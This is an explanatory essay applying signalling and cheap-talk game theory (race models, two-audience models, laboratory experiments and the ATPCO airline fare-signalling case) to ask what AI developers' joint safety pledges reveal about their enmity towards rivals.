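# Confusing signals aimed at regulators and the public with signals aimed at rivals

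## What a cooperative act can show about enmity

Companies that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence sometimes cooperate in public by signing safety pledges, founding standards bodies or calling for the whole field to slow down. Observers often conclude that the companies have become less hostile to one another. Whether that follows depends on how much a visible act can reveal about a hidden motive, which is an older problem in economics and game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice).

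A signal is a statement or act from which others infer something they cannot observe. Wearing a suit to a job interview is one example. An audience is anyone whose reaction to the signal matters to the sender, and most public acts have more than one audience. Suppose two feuding neighbours shake hands at a party in front of their landlord, who has threatened to evict them both. Guests who know about the threat will think the neighbours want to keep their flats, while other guests will think the feud is over. For an AI developer, rivals are one audience. Outsiders, meaning governments, the public, customers, investors and the people it hopes to hire, are in the landlord's position.

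### Enmity in a race

Economists of AI races use "enmity" to mean how much worse off a competitor thinks it would be if a rival won than if it won itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses enmity as a number. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

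A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, whoever caused it, where e is the team's enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

A higher e leads to more risk because enmity increases what a team gains by cutting safety but not what it loses. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, suppose one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. An extra win is worth se, because the team expects s from winning and only s(1 − e) from losing to a rival that took the same precautions. The gain is therefore εse/µ. The loss is ε/n, because the team would have won one race in n anyway and now runs ε more risk of disaster in those races. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), which makes the chance of disaster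 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety. With two teams and µ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 75% at e = 1, 50% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.25.

Enmity in this sense need not involve dislike. A company that admires its rival but would go bankrupt if it lost the race has a high e. Armstrong and colleagues think people can lower e by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But they give every team the same e, and their equilibrium assumes that the teams know it. Real companies have to guess it from signals.

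Guessing wrong about a rival's intentions could have serious consequences. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a repeated game where a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps but carried a growing risk of a setback for that player. The 338 participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had done so in the previous round, or if they had fallen behind. These findings came from exploratory analysis, after the preregistered predictions about risk levels and personal attitudes to risk had failed. The experiment also held the competitive structure fixed, so it did not test enmity. It does suggest that people in a race respond strongly to what they see a rival do.

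Reckless conduct does not prove enmity either. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race towards artificial general intelligence when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving it has negative expected value for them. Market structure can produce much of the behaviour that an observer might attribute to hostility.

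### Cheap talk and costly signals

A company that wants rivals to believe its enmity is low can tell them so. This is cheap talk, a message that is free to send and that nobody can check at the time. Cheap talk can still be informative, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk*. They imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer, Rayco, that doesn't. Rayco has a demanding job and an easy one. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, she will tell the truth and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job instead pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco will learn nothing from the claim. If she wants to exaggerate only a little, Rayco can still learn something from rough statements. Farrell and Rabin suggest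 that a sensible listener starts with the usual meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?"

A cooperative act by an AI developer may show little about its enmity toward rivals. A rival that believes its competitor is friendly has less reason to skimp on precautions, and in the race model precautions slow the rival down. A hostile company would like that at least as much as a friendly one. In this respect, developers look more like the Sally who wants the demanding job regardless.

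The alternative is a costly signal, one whose burden makes it less attractive to senders who do not mean it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the economist Michael Spence's classic example. Employers cannot see how productive applicants are, but they can see education, which takes less effort for the productive. Suppose productive workers are worth a wage of 2 and the others a wage of 1, and a course takes effort equivalent to 0.5 for the productive and 1.5 for the others. If employers pay 2 to anyone with the certificate, a productive worker nets 1.5 by taking the course, compared with 1 without it. A less productive worker would net only 0.5 by taking it, and so stays away. Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern in which different types of sender behave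 differently, so that the signal reveals the type. The signal works even if the course teaches nothing, but it requires the course to take less effort for productive workers. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise distinguishes cheap talk, which is costless and commits nobody, from signalling games, in which a message's cost depends on the sender's type.

Now suppose a government that likes education for its own reasons pays 1.5 to everyone who finishes the course. This fully covers the less productive workers' effort, so they enrol too. Employers can no longer tell the two groups apart and offer every graduate the average wage. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all types behave alike and the signal carries no information. The payment has this effect even though the government hires no one and has no interest in misleading employers.

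There is a second way for a signal to be costly, which matters more for pledges. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals in 2023 as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it backs down, and sorted them into four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in public, such as a promise to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts at the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
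- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can offset them over time, as with investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

A joint safety pledge would belong to the first kind only if somebody would punish a breach. If nobody would notice or mind a breach, the pledge is cheap talk. The punisher may well be an outsider, which is why a second audience can make talk more credible. A second audience can also make talk less credible, and theorists have worked out conditions for both effects.

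Even a real penalty for breaking a promise may be too small. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could feign restraint, wait until it had an overwhelming advantage and then break its word. To rule that out, the penalty has to exceed the gain that even the aggressive government expects, which might be enormous. They add that a sender's type can change when its leaders change. They are writing about states, but companies chasing a very large prize face a similar problem. A pledge might be decent evidence about a company's enmity in the year it signs but poor evidence after a new chief executive arrives.

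### The error in numbers

The mistake about joint acts is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs on evidence. Under this rule, an observer multiplies the prior odds that the sender has low enmity by the act's likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the act from a sender with low enmity divided by its probability from a sender with high enmity.

Suppose an observer is 30% confident that a company has low enmity towards its rivals, and the company then signs a joint statement with them. If a low-enmity company would sign with probability 0.9 and a high-enmity company with probability 0.3, the likelihood ratio is 3. Among 1,000 such companies, 300 would have low enmity and 700 high enmity, and 270 of the low-enmity companies and 210 of the high-enmity companies would sign. Since 270 of the 480 signatories have low enmity, the observer's confidence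 should rise to about 56%.

If governments reward signatories, perhaps with lighter rules, nearly every company has a reason to sign. The probabilities of signing become 0.95 for companies with low enmity and 0.85 for those with high enmity. Of the same 1,000 companies, 285 with low enmity and 595 with high enmity sign. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.12, so confidence that a signatory has low enmity should rise to only about 32%.

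| | No outside reward | Governments reward signing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of signing, low enmity | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Probability of signing, high enmity | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | about 1.12 |
| Confidence in low enmity after a signature | about 56% | about 32% |
| Confidence in low enmity after a refusal | about 6% | about 13% |

The error is to use the first column when the second applies. An observer who makes it has usually read the statement correctly, and may be right that the signatories mean every word, but has misjudged how a hostile company would have behaved. People conclude that a friendly company would be very likely to sign and don't ask how likely a hostile one would be to do the same.

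The correct update in the second column is small but still upward, because a signature is weak evidence of low enmity when there is an outside reward for signing. Even when nearly every company has a reason to sign, a refusal should lower the observer's confidence from 30% to about 13%.

### What outsiders can offer

Each outside audience has something an AI developer wants. Governments can offer lighter rules or hold off from making new ones. Customers bring sales, and investors bring capital. Recruits bring scarce skills, and some of them care about the social effects of what they would be building. The public can offer tolerance, without which the other four are harder to get. A company can gain all of this whatever its enmity, e, because a regulator can see whether the company has signed but not how high its e is.

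Outsiders can also change a company's conduct without changing its enmity towards a rival. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, describes two companies that each either cooperate, by investing properly in safety, or defect, by cutting corners. Let a company's payoff be *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it alone cooperates, *c* if it alone defects and *d* if both defect, and let *p* be the probability it gives to the other's cooperating. It should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. With *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4, *d* = 1 and *p* = 0.5, cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 2.5, so the company cuts corners. Enmity mainly lowers *b*, by making it more painful to be careful and lose. Lower enmity could raise *b* to 2.5, and the company would then cooperate. But a fine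 of 1.5 for cutting corners would also make it cooperate, with *b* still at 0. Someone who sees only the careful conduct can't tell whether enmity fell or a fine was introduced.

Askell and colleagues did notice that developers have several audiences. They wrote that users need information about how companies build AI systems, that governments need to be able to oversee the critical ones, and that companies need to show one another that they follow appropriate norms. Their remedy for all three was more openness. The company's own summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), held that companies can establish trust by publicly committing to a high standard of safety and by working together on benchmarks. It was careful to add that cooperating in this sense does not mean ceasing to compete. Still, the step from public commitment to trust between rivals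 is the one that outside rewards weaken. (The summary was itself a public call for cooperation from a company with rivals, regulators and recruits among its likely readers.)

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) came closer to the problem. Rosenstock uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways in which AI developers express to one another, to users, to regulators and to the public that their work is good for society. Rosenstock counts any observable output as a possible signal, intended or not, adds AI workers to the list of receivers, and notes that the same signal can mean different things to different receivers. Rosenstock argues that observers can't tell an honest company from one that says the same words to please customers and regulators, because nobody can detect intentions, but that they can look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle's high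 leap in front of a predator is hard to fake because only an agile gazelle can do it, whereas harmless frogs can and do copy the bright colours of poisonous ones.

Rosenstock also describes how reward-seekers make a signal less informative once they can earn the reward without having what the signal stands for. In the standard story, a colonial government in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. By that reasoning, rivals would learn most about enmity from a joint pledge made before any government had started to reward pledges.

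## How a second audience changes what a signal reveals

When governments reward every company that signs a pledge, rivals learn very little from a signature about how hostile the company is. A second audience can also make a statement more believable to a rival than it would have been in private. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when each happens, using a cheap-talk model small enough to work through by hand.

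### The two-audience model

A sender knows which of two states the world is in. Two receivers do not know, and each must choose between two actions. Each receiver wants the action that fits the true state and doesn't care what the other receiver does. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each receiver's action. It can talk to a receiver in private or make a single statement that both hear.

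What matters is how much the sender gains, in each state, when a receiver believes the truth instead of the opposite. If this gain from truth is positive, the sender wants the receiver to know the state. If it is negative, the sender would rather mislead her. Let v₁ and v₂ be the sender's gains from truth with the first receiver in states 1 and 2, and let w₁ and w₂ be its gains with the second receiver. A separating equilibrium, in which the sender's words reveal the state, exists:

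- in private with the first receiver, if v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≥ 0
- in private with the second receiver, if w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0
- in public, if v₁ + w₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ + w₂ ≥ 0

For honesty to be an equilibrium, the sender's gains from telling the truth have to be non-negative in both states. Suppose the sender gains from truth in state 1 but loses from it in state 2. It will then claim "state 1" in both states, so a receiver who hears this learns nothing and should keep her prior belief. This is a pooling equilibrium, and the game always has one, even when an honest equilibrium also exists. If the receivers ignore the sender, it has no reason to make its message depend on the state, and they are right to ignore a message that doesn't.

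A sender who can be honest with each receiver in private can also be honest with both in public, because if honesty does not hurt the sender with either receiver, it does not hurt the sender overall. The reverse is false, because a large gain from honesty with one receiver can outweigh a small loss with the other.

In what Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline, the sender could be honest in private with only one of the receivers, and that receiver's presence makes the sender's public statement honest towards the other as well. In mutual discipline, the sender could not be honest with either receiver alone but can be honest in front of both. Their example of mutual discipline is a firm that deals with a union and with the agencies that rate its bonds. The firm wants to look poor to the union and rich to the agencies, so neither could trust it in private, but it cannot tell both lies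 in one public statement.

Subversion occurs when a sender could be honest with one receiver in private but not with a second receiver present. Heads of state at a summit may speak somewhat frankly behind closed doors. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if these leaders had to say everything in front of their publics, the result might be only "vacuous posturing".

### A conciliatory lab and a hostile one

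Suppose an AI lab is conciliatory, with low enmity towards its one rival, or hostile, with high enmity, and only the lab knows which. The rival can keep up its precautions or cut them to go faster. It would rather keep them up against a conciliatory lab and cut them against a hostile one. A conciliatory lab gains 2 if the rival believes the truth about it. A hostile lab loses 3 if the rival believes the truth, because a rival that thought it was conciliatory would stay careful and move more slowly. Both types want to seem conciliatory, so the rival should ignore any private assurance.

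We can now add a regulator that treats labs a little better if it believes they are conciliatory. With this regulator, the lab gains 1 from telling the truth if it is conciliatory and loses 1 if it is hostile. When the lab speaks publicly to both audiences, the totals are +3 for a conciliatory lab and −4 for a hostile one. The regulator's presence only raises a hostile lab's gain from lying from 3 to 4, so the lab will still claim to be conciliatory and the rival will still learn nothing.

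A different regulator might license labs it believes are conciliatory for joint projects, then later inspect their internal records and heavily penalise any that turn out to be hostile. The licence is worth 1 to a conciliatory lab. A hostile lab is better off by 5 if the regulator knows the truth and never gives it the licence. The gains from telling the regulator the truth are now +1 and +5, and the public totals are +3 and +2, so both kinds of lab tell the truth in public. The rival can therefore believe a public statement that it would have been right to ignore in private. This works only if the penalty is large enough. If a hostile lab gained only 2 from the regulator's knowing the truth, its public total would be −1 and it would go back to lying.

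For subversion, suppose that a rival that learns it faces a hostile lab moves its engineers to another product, where it has a better chance, instead of racing. A hostile lab would like that, so its gain from truth with the rival becomes +1, while a conciliatory lab's stays at +2. Both kinds of lab now gain from telling the truth, so the rival can believe what either says in private. Then add a regulator that would restrict a hostile lab severely, so that the gain from truth with the regulator is +1 for a conciliatory lab and −4 for a hostile one. The public totals are +3 and −3, so a hostile lab will call itself conciliatory in public, and neither the regulator nor the rival can learn anything from the public statement.

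Farrell and Gibbons expect a sender in this position to tell the truth privately to the receiver it can be honest with, and to leave the other uninformed. Someone who read only the lab's public statement would be right to learn nothing from it, but it would be a mistake to infer that the two labs had told each other nothing.

Investors can produce mutual discipline. Suppose they prefer to back a hostile lab, so that a conciliatory lab loses 1 if they know the truth about it and a hostile lab gains 4. The lab wants to look conciliatory to its rival and hostile to its investors, so neither could trust it in private. Adding the rival's original values, +2 for a conciliatory lab and −3 for a hostile one, gives a public total of +1 for each type, so the lab can be honest in front of both audiences.

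| Case | Gains with rival (conciliatory, hostile) | Gains with outsider (conciliatory, hostile) | Total in public | Can the rival believe a private statement? | Can the rival believe a public one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | +2, −3 | +1, −1 | +3, −4 | No | No |
| One-sided discipline | +2, −3 | +1, +5 | +3, +2 | No | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | +2, −3 | −1, +4 | +1, +1 | No | Yes |
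| Subversion | +2, +1 | +1, −4 | +3, −3 | Yes | No |
| Full communication | +2, +1 | +1, +5 | +3, +6 | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in how the regulator treats a hostile lab that passes as friendly. The lab, the rival and the wording of the statement could all be identical. When some labs made a joint statement, we therefore need to know what a hostile lab stood to lose with regulators if they believed the statement, not just that they were watching. A regulator counts as an audience in this model only if its beliefs can change how it treats the lab. Otherwise, the lab could disregard it.

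The clean division between discipline and subversion arises partly because the model has only two states. Farrell and Gibbons note that with three, a public statement might identify one state without distinguishing between the other two. For instance, a rival might learn only that a lab was not at the most hostile extreme. The model also leaves out reputation, which could lead a lab to be honest even when lying would serve its short-term interest.

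### Why a lab might stay vague

Even when an honest equilibrium exists, the sender may not be honest, because a pooling equilibrium always exists too. Farrell and Gibbons think the honest equilibrium will usually prevail when both receivers, if left uninformed, would act as though the same state were true. In that situation, a sender who was being ignored could point out that it would have no reason to make its claim if the claim were false. The receivers could check this argument against the sender's incentives and would have no good reason to reject it.

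Things are different if uninformed receivers would each act as though a different state were true. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If neither candidate knows who will get it, both may stay in the hope of being chosen. If the boss reveals the choice, the loser leaves, so a boss who wants to keep both does best to say nothing.

A lab with a rival and investors can be in the same position. Take the mutual discipline case from the table, and suppose that without further news the rival would treat the lab as conciliatory and the investors would treat it as hostile. In the model, the lab gets its gain from truth from each receiver who acts on the true state and zero from each who acts on the wrong one. A conciliatory lab that tells the truth gets 2 from the rival and −1 from the investors, for a total of 1. If it stays vague, it gets 2. A hostile lab gets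 1 from telling the truth and 4 from staying vague. Both kinds of lab therefore prefer to stay vague, even though a public statement from either would have been believable. Bland wording in a joint statement may have little to do with the lab's relationship with its rival. The lab may have chosen it because it lets each audience keep the belief it started with.

### When the signal costs something

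Many public acts are costly to the sender, so they are not cheap talk. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) distinguishes burned money, which costs every sender the same, from signals whose cost depends on the sender's type, such as education in Spence's model. Burned money can sometimes work as a signal, but only if the honest type values the response more than the dishonest type does.

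In the lab example, a conciliatory lab would give up at most 2 to have the rival believe it is conciliatory, while a hostile lab would give up as much as 3. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the hostile lab would therefore also deter the conciliatory one. If the regulator also rewards friendliness, as in the top row of the table, these amounts rise to 3 and 4. A signal could then separate the two kinds of lab only if a conciliatory lab lost no more than 3 by sending it and a hostile lab lost at least 4. A large donation to safety research would not meet this condition, because it costs both the same. Showing the rival the lab's plans might, because a lab that intends to fight has more to lose by revealing them.

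In business, one act often has to signal to both investors and competitors. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studied a firm that knows something about its prospects and has to raise money where a second party, such as a competitor, can see it. *Signaling with Capital Structure Revisited* (Wanzenried, 2002) summarises the model as one in which the firm issues debt and then competes with a rival that doesn't know the level of demand. The rival can draw conclusions from the debt and adjust its behaviour, which changes the firm's profits.

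Gertner and his co-authors found that the reasonable equilibria give the firm the highest expected gross profit, averaged over everything it might know. Suppose demand is equally likely to be high or low. If the rival doesn't learn which, the firm earns 10 when demand is high and 4 when it is low, an average of 7. If the rival does learn, it expands when demand is high and holds back when demand is low, so the firm earns 7 and 5, an average of 6. The firm does better on average when the rival is uninformed, so firms with good and bad prospects will choose the same financing. If the rival had less room to expand, the firm might earn 9 and 6 against an informed rival, an average of 7.5, and its financing would then reveal its prospects.

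The average is what matters because competing lenders only break even. Better loan terms for a firm with good prospects come at the expense of a firm with bad ones, so the effects of loan terms cancel out, but the effects of the rival's reaction do not. Earlier work left out the rival and concentrated on separating equilibria. Gertner and colleagues found that when a rival also sees the signal, often every reasonable equilibrium is pooling.

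An act that separates good firms from bad ones when only investors are watching may fail to do so when a rival is watching too. The result depends largely on how the rival competes. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, made a similar point about financial disclosure, which helps capital markets work but also gives competitors useful information. Whether a firm gains by hiding or sharing what it knows depends on the kind of competition and the kind of information.

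The two audiences can also pull a costly signal in opposite directions. In the model in *Strategic Financing and Information Revelation Amid Market Competition*, a firm with strong prospects is tempted to borrow too much, to impress lenders and get a lower interest rate. A firm with weak prospects is tempted to borrow too little, so that its competitor will think the market is poor and hold back. The incentive to impress lenders is stronger when the firm needs a lot of capital and faces little competition, and the incentive to discourage the competitor is stronger when the reverse is true. In other cases the two incentives cancel out and borrowing isn't distorted. AI developers tend to need a lot of capital and face fierce competition, so if the model applies to them, which is far from certain, their public financing may be less distorted than one would expect from considering either audience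 alone.

### Combining public and private messages

Labs that make public statements can also talk to each other in private. In *How to talk to multiple audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2011) model a sender who can do both. The state can be any number from 0 to 1. The sender wants each receiver's action to equal the state, while each receiver wants an action that differs from the state by a fixed amount, her bias. If a receiver's bias is positive, she will choose a higher action than the sender wants, so the sender is tempted to report a state lower than the true one to her.

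In private, the sender treats each receiver as if the other did not exist. In public, a sender who cares equally about both behaves as though it faced one receiver with the average of their biases. If all states are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error, a bias of ¼ or more in either direction rules out any informative message. With biases of 0 and ½, for example, the sender could tell the first receiver everything in private, but the average is ¼, so a public message would reveal nothing. With biases of −½ and ½, the sender could tell neither receiver anything in private, but the average is 0, so it could reveal the state exactly in public.

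Combining private and public messages can do better than using either alone. Suppose the first receiver has a bias of 0 and the second has a bias of ¼. If all messages are private, the sender tells the first receiver the exact state and the second nothing. If all messages are public, the best it can do is say whether the state is above or below ¾. Goltsman and Pavlov found an equilibrium in which the sender publicly announces "high" or "low", with the border at about 0.73. After "high", it also privately tells the first receiver the exact state, and after "low" it tells her nothing more.

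The silence after "low" keeps the sender honest in public, even though the sender and the first receiver want exactly the same thing. When the state is high, the sender is tempted to say "low" to restrain the second receiver, but it would then lose the frank conversation with the first. The mixture combines public talk, which commits the sender to one story, with private talk, which lets it give some receivers more detail than others. The sender's expected payoff, where 0 would be perfect, is −0.129 with the mixture, −0.135 with public talk only and −0.146 with private talk only. These differences are small, but they show that a public announcement can gain credibility from the private talks that depend on it.

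If two labs put out a dull joint statement and also begin private talks, the statement may reveal more than its wording suggests. That would be so if only labs that had made the statement could join the talks, and if a hostile lab would have had to give up something by joining. Goltsman and Pavlov found no such benefit from combining public and private messages in the two-state model, where the sender reveals either everything or nothing.

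They also point out a limit to the rule that honesty with each receiver in private guarantees honesty in public. The rule holds for cheap talk, but if the sender can make certified statements, two relationships that would each be informative in private can both stop being informative in public. Certified audits of AI models might therefore have different effects from pledges when the audience is mixed.

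### How people behaved in an experiment

In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested the Farrell and Gibbons model on 48 Princeton students in four sessions. In each round a computer tossed a coin, and only the sender saw the result. The sender then reported "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not, and each receiver chose one of two actions. The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, with six different sets of payoffs. They then played 20 rounds in groups of three, in which one message went to two receivers. Each three-person game combined two of the earlier two-person games, so Battaglini and Makarov could see what the extra listener changed. Roles and groups changed at random every round, and the students earned real money.

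Senders behaved much as the model predicts. In the mutual discipline game, they told the truth 43.1% of the time to one receiver in private and 62.5% of the time to the other, where 50% would mean that the message carried no information. With both receivers listening, they told the truth 93.8% of the time. In the subversion game, truth-telling fell clearly, from 97.2% in private to 79.7% in public, though the model predicts a fall to 50%. In all ten comparisons between private and public talk, senders changed or kept their behaviour as the model predicted.

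The receivers did so in eight. One of their mistakes was in the subversion game, where the receiver whose interests matched the sender's believed the message 97.2% of the time in private but only 21.9% of the time in public. Four in five public messages were still true, so she would have done much better by believing all of them. She was right that the second listener gave the sender a reason to lie, but she reacted far too strongly.

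The result was even starker in the one-sided discipline game. The sender told the truth in public 92.2% of the time, because the relationship with one receiver was valuable enough to keep the message honest. The other receiver, whose interests clashed with the sender's, believed the public message only 17.2% of the time. He had believed the sender 55.6% of the time in private, where the sender did have reason to mislead him. Battaglini and Makarov think that these receivers looked at their own conflict with the sender and ignored the other listener. A rival lab could make the same mistake if it dismissed a public statement because the speaker had reason to mislead it, and overlooked that a regulator had made lying too risky.

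The students made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, and they learned fastest in the games that had confused them most. That is mildly encouraging, but labs may not get 20 rounds of practice. The students could also see everyone's payoffs, while a real rival has to guess what a regulator would do to a hostile lab. In a different experiment, described in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters had a sender play an established firm that gains by understating demand to two potential competitors. The messages were more truthful than standard theory predicts, and the receivers noticed. But their decisions about entering the market were no more efficient than they would have been without messages. Two receivers who affect each other's profits, as rival labs do, may learn something true from a public statement and still fail to use it to coordinate.

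### Informing rivals and changing incentives

Farrell and Gibbons describe a case where, unlike in the earlier examples, the sender's message has effects that don't depend on what people believe. During the inflation of the 1970s, firms could calculate their profits as if they were selling their oldest, cheapest inventory or their newest, most expensive inventory. The oldest-inventory method gave higher reported profits and usually a higher tax bill, yet many firms were reluctant to give it up, which puzzled economists. One explanation is that they wanted the stock market to think they were doing well. But the tax bill depended directly on the reported figure, whatever the tax authority believed about the firm.

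A government that gives lighter rules to every signatory of a pledge, whether or not the signatory is friendly, resembles the tax authority. More generally, a joint act by AI labs can give rivals information about a lab's enmity, or it can change every lab's incentives without changing enmity.

The difference may show only when the outside pressure ends. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is conciliatory, and expects only conciliatory labs to keep up their precautions without outside pressure. In the first case, the lab declares itself conciliatory under a regulator whose penalties deter false declarations. The rival believes the declaration and expects the lab to be careful. In the second case, the labs jointly call for a safety rule, and the government adopts it, with inspections and fines large enough that every lab complies. The rival again expects the lab to be careful,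 but still thinks there is only a 30% chance that it is conciliatory. If a later government ends the enforcement, the rival in the first case should still expect the lab to be careful, assuming the lab hasn't changed. In the second case, the rival should see only a 30% chance that the lab will stay careful.

A strict regulator can bring about either result, depending on how much a hostile lab must give up to comply. Suppose that signing a pledge is worth 4 to the lab, 3 from its rival's more careful behaviour and 1 from the regulator, and that breaking the pledge after signing brings a penalty of 5. If complying means giving up 3, the lab does best to sign and comply, for a net gain of 1. The rival sees good conduct and learns nothing about whether the lab is hostile. If complying means giving up 6 and the penalty is unchanged, signing leaves the lab worse off whether it keeps the pledge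 or breaks it, so it refuses to sign and the rival learns that it is hostile.

For the safety tests themselves, the audience no longer matters once inspectors will catch a lab that skips them. The lab's rival can rely on the tests taking place, whether the lab runs them out of goodwill or fear. A rival deciding whether to run the same tests this year therefore needs to know about the inspectors, but not about the lab's motives. The same is true of an observer who cares only about how many tests take place.

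A rule covers only the conduct it specifies. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's enmity affects how careful it is. If a rule sets a minimum level of care, a lab with high enmity may stay exactly at the minimum and look for speed wherever the rule doesn't apply, while a lab with low enmity may go well above it. The two could also behave very differently when the rule comes up for revision.

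The audience also affects how long a signal binds a lab. The lab's conduct is bound only while somebody is willing and able to punish it, often an outsider with its own reasons for caring. If the punishment is customers leaving, it will weaken once customers stop paying attention. A rival deciding whether to match the lab's precautions can accept that uncertainty and reconsider next year. But if the rival is considering merging its main project with the lab's, it can't easily undo the decision, so it needs to know how the lab would behave with nobody watching.

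## Airline announcements that were addressed to competitors

In the two-audience models, everyone knows who is listening and what each listener can do, but investigators usually have to work this out from evidence. In the early 1990s, the US Department of Justice set out to show that airlines were using fare notices, which travel agents could also read, to negotiate prices with each other.

### How airlines used the fare database

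Almost every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, or ATPCO, which a group of airlines owned. They submitted changes at least once every working day, and ATPCO passed these on to the other airlines and to the computer systems that travel agents used for booking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), a court filing that explains the eventual settlement, describes the tools that airlines could use to negotiate:

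- A first ticket date was the date on which a fare would go on sale, often some time in the future.
- A last ticket date was the date on which a fare would stop being on sale.
- A footnote designator was a short code, such as "A" or "32", that identified the footnote containing these dates. An airline could attach the same code to fares on different routes to show that it wanted rivals to treat them as a package.

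An airline that wanted higher fares could file them with a first ticket date in the future. Rivals that agreed would file the same fares for the same routes and date. If a rival made a counterproposal, the airlines could keep postponing the date while they negotiated. A Continental employee explained that they could delay an increase "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers. These proposals were what game theorists call cheap talk, because the airline lost no sales while the fare was not yet available and did not have to raise the fare on the date it had given.

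The airlines ran programs that sorted the changes in the database by date and code across all routes. Travel agents could look at only one route at a time, and their screens didn't show the codes. The codes therefore can't have been meant to inform travellers, but they gave the airlines a way to communicate privately through a public database.

### A threat over Dallas and Atlanta

The Department illustrated the system with an exchange from April 1989. American had offered discount fares on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta, facing low demand on that route, offered the discount on all its flights. American wanted Delta to limit the discount to a few flights.

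American first matched Delta by extending the discount to all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version of the discount that applied to just two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. Finally, it filed the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, and gave them the same code and last ticket date as the Chicago fares. The Department interpreted this as an offer to withdraw the Atlanta fares if, and only if, Delta restricted its Chicago ones.

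A Delta pricing employee noticed the matching amounts and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta withdrew its Chicago discounts and filed new ones for two specific flights. American withdrew the Atlanta fares in response, before their last ticket date. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

The Department treated the early withdrawal as proof that American had meant the last ticket date for Delta. A date meant for travellers would have told them how long they had to buy, but American ended the sale before that date, as soon as Delta complied. This is weak evidence by itself, because an airline can have many reasons to end a sale early. It is much stronger when combined with the shared code and the Delta employee's note, which shows that Delta understood the message. However, this is the government's account,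 and the case never went to trial.

For a few days, travellers between Dallas and Atlanta could buy cheap tickets, but they had no way of knowing that the fares were meant as a threat to Delta.

### The lawsuit and the airlines' defence

The U.S. Department of Justice sued eight airlines and ATPCO on 21 December 1992, after a three-year investigation. The Department alleged that the airlines had agreed to raise fares and end discounts between at least April 1988 and May 1990, and that they had designed and run ATPCO's database in a way that helped them coordinate (*Justice Department Files Price Fixing Suit Against Eight Airlines*, 1992). United and USAir settled the same day, and the other six airlines and ATPCO settled in March 1994. None of the airlines admitted wrongdoing.

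Government lawyers counted more than 50 price-fixing agreements covering hundreds of routes. They put the cost to travellers at up to $1.9 billion from 1988 to 1992, but an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1994) shows that this figure simply assumes that each of the about 240 million tickets sold in those years cost $8 more. The court filing has a more careful estimate, in which an economist studied 29 of the 400 routes affected by a single agreement and calculated that travellers on those routes had paid at least $11 million more than they would have without it.

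The government had no power to seek refunds, but travellers had brought their own lawsuit in 1990. The airlines denied wrongdoing in that case too, but agreed to a settlement worth $458 million. It covered discount coupons, court costs and lawyers' fees, according to Deseret News' *Air coupons mailed in price-fixing case* (1994).

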